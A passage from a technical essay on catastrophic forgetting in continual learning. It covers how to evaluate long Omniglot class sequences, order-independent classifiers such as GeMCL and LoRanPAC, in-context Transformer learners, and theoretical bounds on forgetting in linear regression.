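Javed and White tested one learner as it went, while Beaulieu and colleagues started afresh for each length. If nothing else changes, the two methods have the same expected result, because the first 100 classes of a random 600-class sequence are themselves a random 100-class sequence. Separate runs make the points on the curve more independent, since a bad start in one run can't affect the others, but they take 35,775 updates instead of 9,000.

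ANML's learning rate also changed with the length of the sequence. An invented example shows how this affects the curve. With a high learning rate, a learner reaches 95% accuracy on each new class, then loses 1% of its current accuracy on that class with every later class. With a low rate, it reaches only 60% but loses 0.1% each time. The table gives the average accuracy over all classes.

| Classes | High rate | Low rate | Best rate for this length |
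|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.8% | 59.7% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 60.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| 600 | 15.8% | 45.1% | 45.1% |

The last column, the tuned curve, shows the best accuracy attainable at each length when the length is known in advance, but no single learner follows it. A learner that scores 90.8% at ten classes falls to 15.8% at 600, and one that scores 45.1% at 600 scored only 59.7% at ten. The tuned curve is reasonable to report, but it can hide much of a single learner's decline.

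### Tuning without seeing the whole sequence

Choosing even a single learning rate can use information that the learner should not have. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes that choosing settings by their results on all tasks breaks the rule that a learner visits each task once, in order. Mai and colleagues therefore tune on one part of the stream and use the other for final training and evaluation. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) goes further and takes the tuning sequence from a different dataset. Javed and White tried ten learning rates on five validation sequences before running 50 test sequences.

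Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, allow tuning on only the first few per cent of a system's lifetime. The systems they tested generally did poorly this way. The invented learner above shows one way this can happen. Tuning on the first 60 of 600 classes would favour the high rate, by 72% to 58%, and the learner would end at 15.8% instead of 45.1%. That poor result is informative for someone who wants to know how a system will cope with an unknown future. A comparison of methods at a known length should use a tuning sequence about as long as the test.

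### How often to test

Testing the final network on all its training images takes 9,000 evaluations for 600 classes of 15 images. Re-testing every image seen so far after each class takes

15 × (1 + 2 + … + 600) = 15 × 600 × 601 / 2 = 2,704,500

evaluations, about 300 times as many. Testing after every update instead of every class would take 40,504,500.

The full set of tests takes less computation for OML and ANML because their convolutional layers are frozen. The test program can compute each image's features once, store them, and run only the trainable layers at each re-test. If all of a network's layers keep changing, the program has to recompute the features every time.

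Several cheaper schemes answer different questions:

- Testing all images after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 classes, and again after 600, takes 24,345 evaluations. It gives a good average curve with few points on it.
- Testing one random image of every class seen so far, after each new class, takes 180,300. It follows the average closely but says little about any single class.
- Tracking the first class and every thirtieth class after it takes 94,500, with all 15 images tested after each new class. It shows whether a class fades gradually or disappears at once, but only for 20 classes.

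Infrequent tests can miss temporary drops in accuracy. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested replay learners during training, on 1,000 examples per task. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered. On 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks, the lowest accuracy on an old task averaged 0.5% when they tested after every update and 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 updates. The usual tests at the ends of tasks gave a final average accuracy of 32.9% and did not reveal these drops. In a single pass over Omniglot, a new class arrives every 15 updates, so testing after each class leaves only short gaps. With thousands of updates per class, it would be worth adding several closely spaced tests just after a few of the class changes.

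### What counts as one observation

Beaulieu and colleagues compared ANML with its shuffled control at 600 classes and reported p = 1.27 × 10^−34. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the results together and checks how often those in one group exceed those in the other. There were 100 runs in each group, which makes 10,000 pairs. If every shuffled run beats every sequential run, the count is 5,000 above what chance predicts, with a standard deviation of

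√(100 × 100 × 201 / 12) ≈ 409

The count is then about 12.2 standard deviations from the value expected by chance, and the one-sided p-value is about 1.3 × 10^−34. Tied scores can account for the small difference from the reported figure. This p-value is about as small as the test can give with 100 runs on each side, and it means that the two groups did not overlap. It would have been the same if the shuffled runs had led by a tenth of a point instead of seven, with no overlap.

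The test also assumes 100 independent runs per group, but these came from ten meta-trained networks with ten sequences each. Runs of the same network share their starting weights, so a lucky round of meta-training improves all ten. If s_b is the standard deviation between networks and s_w the standard deviation between runs of one network, the average over M networks with R runs each has variance

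s_b² / M + s_w² / (M × R)

Adding runs per network reduces only the error from variation between runs, not the error from variation between networks. If the standard deviation is two points both between networks and between runs of the same network, ten networks with ten runs each give a standard error of 0.66 points. Treating the 100 runs as independent would understate it as 0.28. Running each network 100 times instead of ten would reduce the standard error only to 0.64.

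For a claim about a training method, the unit of analysis should therefore be one independently trained network, with its runs averaged first. If all ten averages in one condition are higher than all ten in the other, the exact one-sided p-value is 1/184,756, or about 5 × 10^−6. If the same ten networks were used in both conditions, a paired comparison is more suitable, and ten differences in the same direction give a p-value of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. ANML's loss from sequential training is convincing by any of these calculations. For a claim about one particular trained network, the unit should be the sequence. Individual images and classes are never independent units here, because their scores all come from the same run.

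Even with ten networks, the statistics can't show how much the result would change with another collection of characters, because all ten were trained on the same characters and tested on characters from the same pool.

### A specification for 600 classes

The design below uses all 1,623 Omniglot characters. It leaves fewer of them for preparation than the published experiments did, which allows tuning on a long sequence of unfamiliar characters but means the results would not be directly comparable. Each run evaluates training images at most 123,900 times, under 5% of what a full re-test after every class would require.

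| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Characters | Use 523 for preparation, 500 for tuning and 600 for the test, with no overlap |
| Sequence | Present one character at a time, with 15 training images each, in a single pass; no character returns |
| Answers | Give no task labels, and let the learner choose among all characters seen so far |
| Preparation | Train ten networks per method from different random starts, with the same number of practice images for every method |
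| Order | Use the same ten random orders for every network; report any deliberately easy or hard orders separately |
| Tuning | Choose one learning rate per method on 500-character sequences, then keep it for the whole test |
| Control | Train each network on the same 600 characters in shuffled order, with the same number of updates and its own tuned learning rate |
| Training re-tests | Test each character just after training on it, all characters seen so far after 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 600, and 20 evenly spaced characters after every step |
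| Held-out tests | Test five new images of every character seen so far at the same six lengths |
| Analysis | Average the ten runs of each network, compare the network averages, and report the spread between networks and between orders |
| Recurrence | Run it as a separate experiment, and state the average number of steps before a character returns |

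## Learners that do not depend on order, and learners trained on shorter sequences

OML and ANML learn the test characters by gradient steps, each starting from the weights the previous step left, so the final network depends on the order of the images. An order-independent learner ends with the same model even if its data is shuffled, so its relative drop is zero at every length.

A learner can avoid depending on the order of its data by keeping totals instead of taking gradient steps. For example, a learner might have to estimate the typical value of one feature from three images, with values 2, 4 and 6. If it starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new value, it ends at 4.25 when the values arrive in ascending order and 2.75 in descending order. If it keeps a count and a sum, it ends with a count of 3 and a sum of 12 in either order, which gives a mean of 4.

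### One Gaussian per class

Banayeeanzade, Mirzaiezadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, built a classifier on this principle, Generative Meta-Continual Learning (GeMCL). An encoder with fewer than 115,000 weights turns each image into a list of features and stays frozen during the test sequence. GeMCL treats the features of each class as following a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, with its own mean m_j and variance v_j for each feature j. In the simpler of its two versions, it gives a new image with features z_j to the class with the smallest value of

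sum over j of [(z_j − m_j)² / v_j + log v_j]

A mismatch on a feature therefore counts for less if drawings of that class vary a lot on it.

For each class, GeMCL needs only the number of images n, the sum of each feature and the sum of its squares. The three values above have squares that add up to 56, so their variance is 56/3 − 4² = 2.67. Fifteen drawings are too few to estimate a variance reliably, so GeMCL combines the observed variance with what it knows from the practice characters:

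v_j = (2β₀ + n × observed variance) / (2α₀ + n − 1)

The constants α₀ and β₀ come from how much drawings of the same practice character usually vary. After a single image, the observed variance is zero and the formula gives β₀/α₀. As more images arrive, the observed variance has more influence on the result. The full version of GeMCL averages over all plausible means and variances instead of choosing the most probable ones, but it uses the same totals.

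The sums don't depend on the order of the images, so neither does the final model. Each new image changes only the totals of its own class. If the toy network had stored class means, even 9,000 images of C would not have changed A's mean.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model immune to catastrophic forgetting if its accuracy and decision boundaries are identical after sequential and shuffled training. Identical boundaries are the stricter requirement, because two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. A program that ignores its training data would also count as immune, so immunity is informative only alongside accuracy.

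Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024) describe the limits of this approach in *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle*, concluding that a network with a fixed memory must forget something. Their argument relies on sufficient statistics, which are totals that contain everything the data reveal about a model's parameters. According to a theorem from the 1930s, only the exponential family of distributions has sufficient statistics that stay the same size however many examples arrive. This family includes the Gaussian but not deep networks. The theorem does not predict how much a network must forget, though, and a network can lose many details of its training data without mislabelling anything.

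They also give an example of a learner whose error rises even though it does not depend on order. A linear model on a frozen encoder, updated from running totals, had to reconstruct waves from noisy, shifted copies. Its mean squared error rose from 0.001 with ten kinds of wave to 0.228 with 500. A network trained offline did little better with 500 kinds (0.198). Order cannot explain the rise, but more kinds of wave are harder to tell apart, and a linear model of fixed size has to fit them all.

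### Accuracy at 600 characters

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared GeMCL with two forms of logistic regression (a single softmax output layer trained by gradient steps). The usual form updates the weights of every class at each step, while the other updates only those of the current class, which removes part of the interference. They tested all three on 600 new Omniglot characters with 15 training images each, using either a meta-trained encoder or one with ordinary pre-training.

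| Classifier | Meta-trained, in sequence | Meta-trained, shuffled | Pre-trained, in sequence | Pre-trained, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeMCL | 86.9% | 86.9% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Logistic regression, current class only | 72.8% | 86.8% | 61.0% | 74.2% |
| Logistic regression, all classes | 61.9% | 82.9% | 23.6% | 77.8% |

ANML scored 63.8% with the same number of characters and images. It reached 71% when it saw the images once in shuffled order, so avoiding forgetting explains only part of GeMCL's 23-point lead.

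The last column shows a drawback of GeMCL's simplicity. With ordinary pre-trained features and shuffled data, the usual logistic regression was about two points better than GeMCL. On 20 classes of photographs from Mini-ImageNet, with 100 training images each, the gap was five points (60.9% against 55.9%). GeMCL models each class as a Gaussian, which is restrictive, and a classifier that compares the classes directly can do better if it doesn't have to learn them in sequence.

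GeMCL's accuracy also falls somewhat as the number of characters grows, both on average and on the first character learned. OML and ANML fall much further, so GeMCL's lead widens with length. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute GeMCL's decline to generalisation. Forgetting cannot be the cause, because the totals for the first character do not change as later ones are learned, so the remaining cause is crowding.

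Lee and colleagues measured this decline on CASIA, a collection of Chinese handwriting with 3.9 million images of about 7,400 characters. With ten training images per character, GeMCL's error was 0.2% for 10 characters, 1.2% for 100 and 3.6% for 500. If every image were equally easy to mislabel, an error of 0.2% for 10 characters would imply about 10% for 500. The measured error was lower probably because a small share of ambiguous images causes most of the errors, as in the uneven crowding model.

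### What the frozen encoder leaves out

GeMCL arguably avoids the hard part of continual learning, because its encoder learns which features matter beforehand, on practice data that it can revisit as often as necessary. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that suitable practice data may not exist. They also concede that the encoder never adapts to new classes, so what it could learn from one class cannot improve its features for the others. They add that freezing the encoder may lower overall accuracy, especially in short sequences, where forgetting matters less.

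They reply by pointing to the result with the pre-trained encoder. This encoder had not been trained for continual learning, yet GeMCL scored 75.9% with it in sequence, 14 points more than ordinary logistic regression on a meta-trained encoder. A good result therefore requires no special training for sequential learning, though it still depends on good features, which here came from training on other handwritten characters. OML and ANML also freeze most of their layers or rely on features learned in advance, so the objection applies to them too.

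GeMCL's features transfer to other handwriting. Lee and colleagues trained encoders on CASIA and tested them on ten Omniglot characters. GeMCL's error was 2.3%, compared with 0.8% when its encoder was trained on Omniglot instead. Training on CASIA rather than Omniglot raised OML's error from 4.6% to 44.5%. GeMCL also did far better than OML in the earlier test on MNIST digits.

If the encoder learned during the sequence, the totals would still describe old classes using the old features, and the learner could not recompute them without the old images. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) presents this as a dilemma, because freezing the encoder limits new learning but changing it makes the accumulated totals invalid.

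Order independence can be a drawback. Lee and colleagues point out that real training data may form a curriculum, in which later lessons build on earlier ones, and a learner that ignores order cannot benefit from this. If the appearance of a class changed over time, such a learner would also average old and new examples, even when only the new ones were still relevant.

### Classifiers on large pre-trained models

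Large pre-trained models partly avoid the encoder problem because their features already suit many kinds of images. The simplest method, SimpleCIL, assigns each image to the class with the most similar average features. RanPAC uses a more flexible classifier, and its accuracy barely changed across the 90 class orders that Lai and colleagues tested. *LoRanPAC* (Peng, Agterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes RanPAC and proposes a successor, also called LoRanPAC.

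RanPAC passes each image through a frozen vision transformer, a type of image network, to get 768 features. It multiplies these by a fixed random matrix to make 10,000 new features and sets the negative ones to zero, which makes the classes easier to separate. It then fits the output weights W by ridge regression. This method minimises the squared difference between the scores and their targets (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

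W = (G + λI)⁻¹ M, where G = sum of h hᵀ and M = sum of h yᵀ

Here h is the list of features for one training image, y is its list of targets, and I is the identity matrix. G records which features are active together, and M records which features go with which class. Both are sums over images, so the learner can add each image's contribution and then discard the image. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) gives a short proof that the result is exactly the ridge solution computed on all the data at once. For RanPAC, G has 100 million entries regardless of the number of classes.

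Unlike GeMCL, this classifier changes its weights for old classes. *SPARCL* (2026) points out that all classes share the inverse of G + λI, so new images can alter a class's weights even when its label totals stay the same. In the toy example with λ = 1, the weight from the ink feature to A's score is 0.25 after one image each of A and B, then falls to 0.17 after nine images of C. But an image of A still scores 0.59 for A and 0.16 for C, because G and M still include the first image of A when the classifier recalculates its weights. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) avoids this interaction by updating only the class means and using a fixed, shared covariance, which describes how features vary together.

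Peng and colleagues tested sequences of up to 300 classes presented one at a time. The table compares LoRanPAC with SimpleCIL and with a linear classifier that uses the same random features as LoRanPAC but is trained by gradient steps on all the data in shuffled order.

| Images | Classes | SimpleCIL | LoRanPAC, groups of 20 | LoRanPAC, one at a time | Shuffled linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
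| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.5% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| StanfordCars | 196 | 35.5% | 74.4% | 74.3% | 73.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 80.5% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 58.7% | 63.2% | 62.8% | 59.3% |
| OmniBenchmark | 300 | 70.2% | 79.7% | 79.3% | 80.0% |

LoRanPAC lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy on these datasets when the classes were presented one at a time, while many gradient-based methods became markedly less accurate or impractical. EASE, which adds small trainable modules for each task, would need more than 117 million extra weights for 100 single-class tasks, while the pre-trained network has fewer than 87 million. SimpleCIL gives the same results however the classes are grouped, but it mislabels almost two thirds of the cars. A method that avoids forgetting can still be inaccurate if it relies on class averages that are too crude to separate the classes.

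RanPAC had much more trouble when classes arrived one at a time. On two of the eight datasets in the full experiment, its average final accuracy was only about 36%, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The likely cause is the choice of λ, which may depend on the order of the classes even though the sums do not. RanPAC tries 17 values and picks one by testing them on a small part of the training data, which may be too small or unrepresentative when it contains only one new class.

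A similar failure occurred with groups of five classes from ImageNet-A and StanfordCars. At several points in the sequence, RanPAC's accuracy was close to zero on every class seen so far, yet it finished at 56.5% and 58.0%. G and M still contained everything they had before the collapse, and a better λ could restore the accuracy without retraining. On an accuracy curve, though, the collapse would look like catastrophic forgetting.

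Rounding errors can also make accuracy fall as the sequence gets longer. Some methods save time by updating the inverse matrix directly instead of recomputing it from G. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but Peng and colleagues found that rounding errors in the direct update accumulate over long sequences and ruin the accuracy. LoRanPAC uses 100,000 random features, which makes the problem worse, because some combinations of features hardly vary and the calculation magnifies tiny errors in them. It therefore discards the combinations that vary least as it goes. With none discarded, final accuracy was nearly zero, and with 5% or more discarded, it was stable. Discarding them makes LoRanPAC's solution approximate, so it is no longer exactly order-independent.

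Many of these methods also fine-tune the encoder on the first task before freezing it. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects, this had almost no effect on LoRanPAC's accuracy when the first task had five classes, but raised it from 73.6% to 79.1% when the first task had 20. Training the encoder on some of the test classes can therefore help, but it makes the final model depend on which classes come first.

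The results also depend on the pre-trained network. When Peng and colleagues replaced it with one trained on a larger version of ImageNet, LoRanPAC's accuracy with classes learned in groups of 20 dropped from 63.2% to 55.1% on ImageNet-A and from 74.4% to 69.0% on StanfordCars. ImageNet-A consists of difficult photographs of ordinary ImageNet classes, so the original network had already learned those classes from other photographs. *CIFNet* (2025) acknowledges that methods of this kind may do worse when new images differ strongly from the pre-training data.

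The approach also extends to audio and text. *Exemplar-Free Analytic Learning for Multi-Label Audio Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) applies ridge regression with running totals to sound recordings. In *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025), an ensemble of Gaussian classifiers on a frozen language model matched the accuracy of joint training on text classification, while class averages alone were much less accurate.

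### The trajectory as context

A learner can also keep all its weights fixed and take the training examples as input. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (Lee, Son and Kim, 2023) puts the images and labels of a trajectory into one long sequence, followed by a test image. Predicting that image's label is then the same kind of problem as predicting the next word of a text.

The network is a Transformer, the type behind most language models. It stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every item it reads. A new item produces a query, and the network retrieves a weighted average of the stored values, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the query. If a test image matches the keys of earlier images of the same character, the network can retrieve their label. It learns to do this from many practice trajectories during meta-training. Each new class gets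 a random label from a fixed vocabulary, so the network has to use the items it has read to tell which label belongs to which character.

A standard Transformer's memory grows with every example, and each new item takes more computation than the last. Lee, Son and Kim argue that this still counts as continual learning because the network uses its stored keys and values instead of the original images. That is reasonable, but storing them makes the learner similar to a program that saves its training set. Re-testing it on the training images would therefore be a weak test, and they used held-out images. They also tested a linear Transformer, which adds each new item to a matrix of fixed size. This resembles the running total M in ridge regression, except that what the later layers add for each item depends on earlier items, so order can still matter.

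On 100 CASIA characters with five training images each, the error was 0.8% for GeMCL, 1.0% for the standard Transformer, 2.3% for the linear Transformer and 6.8% for OML. On 20 characters, it was 0.4% for the standard Transformer, 0.7% for the linear Transformer and 3.2% for OML. The linear Transformer's error rose by the largest factor, which Lee, Son and Kim expected because it had to fit more information into a memory of the same size. GeMCL's small advantage is limited to classification, the only kind of task it can do, whereas the Transformers can also learn tasks such as completing an image.

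Transformers need many practice classes. On 20 new Omniglot characters, the linear Transformer mislabelled 36.0% of the images, although its error on practice characters was almost zero. The standard Transformer mislabelled 13.7%. Omniglot provided only 963 practice characters, while CASIA has over six times as many. With so few, both models partly memorised the characters instead of learning a general way to recognise new ones.

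Recurrent networks, an older design, can learn in a similar way. Babu (2025), in *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures*, placed a fixed-size memory in every layer of a network and tested it on sequences of 5 to 20 Omniglot characters. The network's accuracy fell more slowly with length than that of OML or ANML. In sequences of 20, it averaged 93.2% on the first 19 characters, only slightly above ANML's 91.8%. Babu lengthened the practice sequences gradually, because training on long ones from the start was difficult.

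### Streams longer than the practice ones

In the experiment by Lee, Son and Kim, the practice trajectories were as long as the test ones. Lee and colleagues' 2024 paper tested learners on trajectories up to 50 times as long as those they had practised on. All the learners practised on CASIA trajectories of 100 examples, made up of ten characters with ten images each.

One test lengthened the trajectories by adding characters, with ten images of each, while the other kept ten characters and added images. The table compares the error in the two tests for the same total number of examples.

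| Total examples | OML, more characters | OML, more images | Transformer, more characters | Transformer, more images | GeMCL, more characters | GeMCL, more images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 3.3% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 8.5% | 2.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 15.9% | 3.1% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
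| 2,000 | 28.6% | 3.9% | 95.2% | 89.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 56.4% | not tested | 98.0% | not tested | 3.6% | not tested |

Adding characters increases both the number of possible answers and the number of updates, so the first test cannot separate crowding from overwriting. In the second test, the learner always chooses among ten characters, so crowding stays the same, and extra images should make each character easier to recognise. The extra images reduced the error of a network trained offline from scratch from 16.5% to 1.2%, but OML's error rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The first character now had 1,800 updates after it instead of 90, and the damage from these updates outweighed the benefit of the extra images.

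The number of updates has a real but small effect. After 2,000 updates, OML's error was 3.9% with ten characters and 28.6% with 200, so the number of updates alone explains little of its decline in the first test. Some of the difference could come from crowding, greater interference from the 190 additional characters, or having only ten images of each character instead of 200.

Part of OML's decline may also come from unsuitable settings. Lee and colleagues tuned every method for trajectories of 100 examples, and a learning rate that works for 100 updates may be too high for 2,000.

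The Transformer's error jumped from 0.4% to about 50% when the trajectory was twice as long as in practice, and it made almost no difference whether the extra examples came from new characters or old ones. The figures fit a learner that uses only 100 consecutive examples, the length of a practice trajectory. In the first test, with ten images per character, 100 examples cover ten characters, which predicts errors of 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%. In the second test, 100 examples cover five of the ten characters when there are 20 images of each, two when there are 50, and one when there are 100 or more, which predicts errors of 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%. All nine predictions are within one percentage point of the measured error.

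This is a failure to generalise to longer inputs, a known weakness of Transformers, not forgetting. The weights never change and the keys and values of every example are still in memory, but the network was not trained to use a memory of that size. Lack of capacity cannot explain the failure either, since the Transformer in the 2023 experiment handled 500 examples of 100 characters with an error of 1.0% after training at that length.

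Researchers using the usual measurements could easily mistake a Transformer that uses only 100 examples for a learner that forgets. The average errors do not show which 100 examples the Transformer used. If it used the last 100, its position profile would look exactly like that of a learner that forgets. The shuffled control could also mislead, because any 100 consecutive examples in a shuffled stream of 200 from ten characters would include about ten of each character, so the Transformer might label nearly everything correctly. The relative drop would then be about 50%, even though the Transformer had overwritten nothing.

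Practising on longer trajectories and repeating the test would distinguish the two explanations. If the error stays low up to the new practice length and then jumps again, the limit comes from the length of the practice trajectories. Replay and penalties on weight changes would not help in that case, because they protect weights from being overwritten, and overwriting would not be the cause of the error.

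## What mathematical models predict about forgetting and length

An experiment with 600 characters shows how much one network forgets on one set of images. A mathematical model can cover every sequence of a given kind, at any length, but only if the learner is simple enough to analyse. Most theory of forgetting therefore deals with linear regression, where the learner predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed the basic case in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, and later papers have sharpened their results.

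### Each task removes part of the error

The learner has a list w of d weights. Each task is a set of inputs with their correct outputs, small enough that many settings of the weights fit it perfectly. Evron and colleagues assume that at least one setting, w*, fits all the tasks. The learner starts with all weights at zero and trains on each task until its error on that task is zero, then moves on to the next. It stores no examples and uses no penalty.

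Gradient descent can change the weights only along the directions of the current inputs, so it ends at the nearest setting that fits the task. Let e = w − w* be the learner's remaining error. Training on task t removes the part of e that lies along the task's inputs and leaves the rest alone:

e_t = P_t e_{t−1}

Here P_t is the projection onto the directions that task t leaves free. Forgetting after k tasks is the mean loss on all of them:

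F(k) = (1/k) × sum over t from 1 to k of ‖X_t w_k − y_t‖²

X_t holds the inputs of task t, y_t holds the correct outputs, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The loss on each task was zero just after training on it, so any loss at the end is forgetting. F(k) is computed on the training data, so it does not measure generalisation.

### Two tasks

Suppose there are two weights, and each of two tasks has a single input of length 1. The angle between the inputs is θ. After task one, the error is at right angles to the first input. If its length is m, its component along the second input is m sin θ, and training on task two removes this component. The removed piece also points partly along the first input, by a factor of cos θ. The prediction for task one was exact and is now wrong by m sin θ cos θ, so

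loss on task one = m² sin²θ cos²θ

The sine reflects how much error was left to correct on task two, and the cosine reflects how much of that correction affects task one. Identical tasks leave nothing to correct, and corrections for orthogonal tasks don't affect each other. With m = 1, the loss is 0.03 at both 10 and 80 degrees and peaks at 0.25 at 45 degrees.

If the learner keeps alternating between the tasks, each further step multiplies the length of the error by cos θ. After k steps, ending with task two, the loss on task one is m² sin²θ (cos²θ)^(k−1). The table gives this loss for m = 1.

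| Angle between the inputs | 2 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 0.0048 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| 13° | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.000002 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.000001 | practically 0 |

Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but that forgetting shrinks very slowly as the tasks are repeated. Evron and colleagues point out that the effect of similarity therefore depends on how many times the tasks have been repeated.

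### A bad order

When each task comes only once, a sequence in which consecutive tasks are very similar can cause severe forgetting. In an invented example with two weights, 600 tasks each have one input of length 1, and the direction of the input turns by 0.15 degrees from each task to the next, or 90 degrees in total. After the first task, the error in the weights has length 1. It then turns with the inputs but hardly shrinks, because training on each task corrects very little of it.

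The loss on the first task is 0.0025 after 20 tasks, 0.07 after 100, 0.50 after 300 and 0.996 after 600.

Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which this happens to nearly all the tasks. Most of their tasks lie close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last. When the inputs and w* are scaled so that forgetting cannot exceed 1, worst-case forgetting approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer.

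### Why random order helps

By Pythagoras' theorem, each task reduces the squared length of the error by the squared length of the piece it removes. The error starts with squared length ‖w*‖², so the average reduction over k tasks is at most ‖w*‖²/k. A small reduction means the learner was already doing well on the new task before training on it. In random order, the next task is typical of the whole collection, including the tasks already learned, so the learner must usually be doing well on those too. This doesn't follow for the rotating sequence, because the next task resembles only the most recent ones.

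This argument applies to the average loss over all steps. Proving that the loss is also small at the last step is much harder, and the known bounds improved only gradually.

Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that when T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, the worst-case forgetting after k steps is at least T²/(24ek), where e is about 2.718, and at most the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k), where r is the largest number of independent examples in any task. These bounds hold when T is at least 3 and there are more than T cycles. The bound T²/√k is informative only when k exceeds T⁴, which is 10,000 steps for ten tasks. For tasks in random order, they proved that expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where r̄ is the average number of independent examples per task. After 600 tasks, this bound is below 1 only if d − r̄ is less than 67, so it is uninformative for any large network.

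In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved the first bound on forgetting that does not depend on the number of weights. They also proved the first bound for tasks in random order without repeats, which shows that random order alone can prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) improved the rate both with and without repeats.

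Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, showed that no learner can guarantee an average loss over the whole collection that falls faster than 1/k, where k is the length of the sequence. They reached this limit with a penalty on moving the weights, (λ_t/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖², whose strength λ_t increases with every task. Over 600 tasks, λ_t increases about 300-fold, so the learner changes less and less. The schedule depends on k, so the learner has to know the length in advance.

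Levinstein and colleagues left open whether a learner could reach 1/k without a penalty. Dereziński and Dong came closer in April 2026 with *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, and in June they published a full proof in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. Two AI models found the proof. Gemini Deep Think suggested a connection to operator theory, although it cited a theorem that doesn't exist, and ChatGPT Pro then produced an elementary proof.

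*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives an arguably simpler proof and an explicit bound. If the loss is half the squared error, expected forgetting is at most 10R²‖w*‖²/k, where R is the largest factor by which any task's data matrix can stretch a weight vector.

The table compares the rates for random order, leaving out constant factors. The last column shows how many times smaller each bound is after 600 tasks than after 20.

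| Result | Learner | Worst-case rate | Reduction from 20 to 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | No penalty | (d − r̄)/k | 30 times |
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | No penalty | 1/k^(1/4) | 2.3 times |
| Attia and colleagues, 2025 | No penalty | 1/k^(1/2) | 5.5 times |
| Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed penalty | (log k)/k | 14 times |
| Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | Increasing penalty | 1/k | 30 times |
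| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | No penalty | 1/k^(3/4) | 13 times |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | No penalty | 1/k | 30 times |

The 2025 result of Evron and colleagues also includes two rates that fall as 1/k. One, √(d − r̄)/k, depends on the number of weights, d, and the other, √(T r̄)/k, depends on the number of tasks, T. The smallest of the three rates applies.

### A stream of new classes

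These bounds still apply when tasks rarely repeat, as in random draws from a huge collection. But they require a single w* of fixed size that solves every task. In class-incremental learning, every new class needs its own output weights, so w* gets larger as the sequence gets longer.

The toy network with classes A, B and C illustrates the difference. All its classes share the ink feature, so inputs from any two classes are 60 degrees apart. Suppose the network learns by regression, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and fits one image per step exactly. In one version, A, B and C repeat in turn, while in the other, every step brings a new class with the ink feature and one feature of its own. The table gives the mean loss, defined as half the squared error, on all classes seen so far.

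| Steps | A, B and C in turn | A new class at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.216 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.253 |
| 600 | practically 0 | 0.332 |

Forgetting quickly disappears when classes return, but rises towards one third when classes are new. For comparison, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of one half. Randomizing the order of the new classes can't reduce forgetting, because they are all related to each other in the same way.

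The network in the second version still labels every image correctly, but after 20 classes, its score for the first class on that class's own image is only about one millionth higher than its score for the latest class. A tiny variation between drawings could therefore reverse the result. This damage shows up in the regression loss long before it shows up in accuracy.

Schliserman and Koren's bound is no help with new classes either. Weights that output 1 for all n images of a class must satisfy R²‖w‖² ≥ n, so for N classes R²‖w*‖² is at least nN, and the bound after k steps is at least 10nN/k. A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of n/2 per class. The bound can be lower than that loss only when k exceeds 20N, meaning each class has appeared more than 20 times on average. In the SCoLe experiments, where plain networks did accumulate knowledge, the CIFAR-100 classes appeared about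 50 times each.

An uninformative bound does not imply severe forgetting, though. New classes with orthogonal features would not interfere with each other at all.

### Do similar tasks cause more forgetting?

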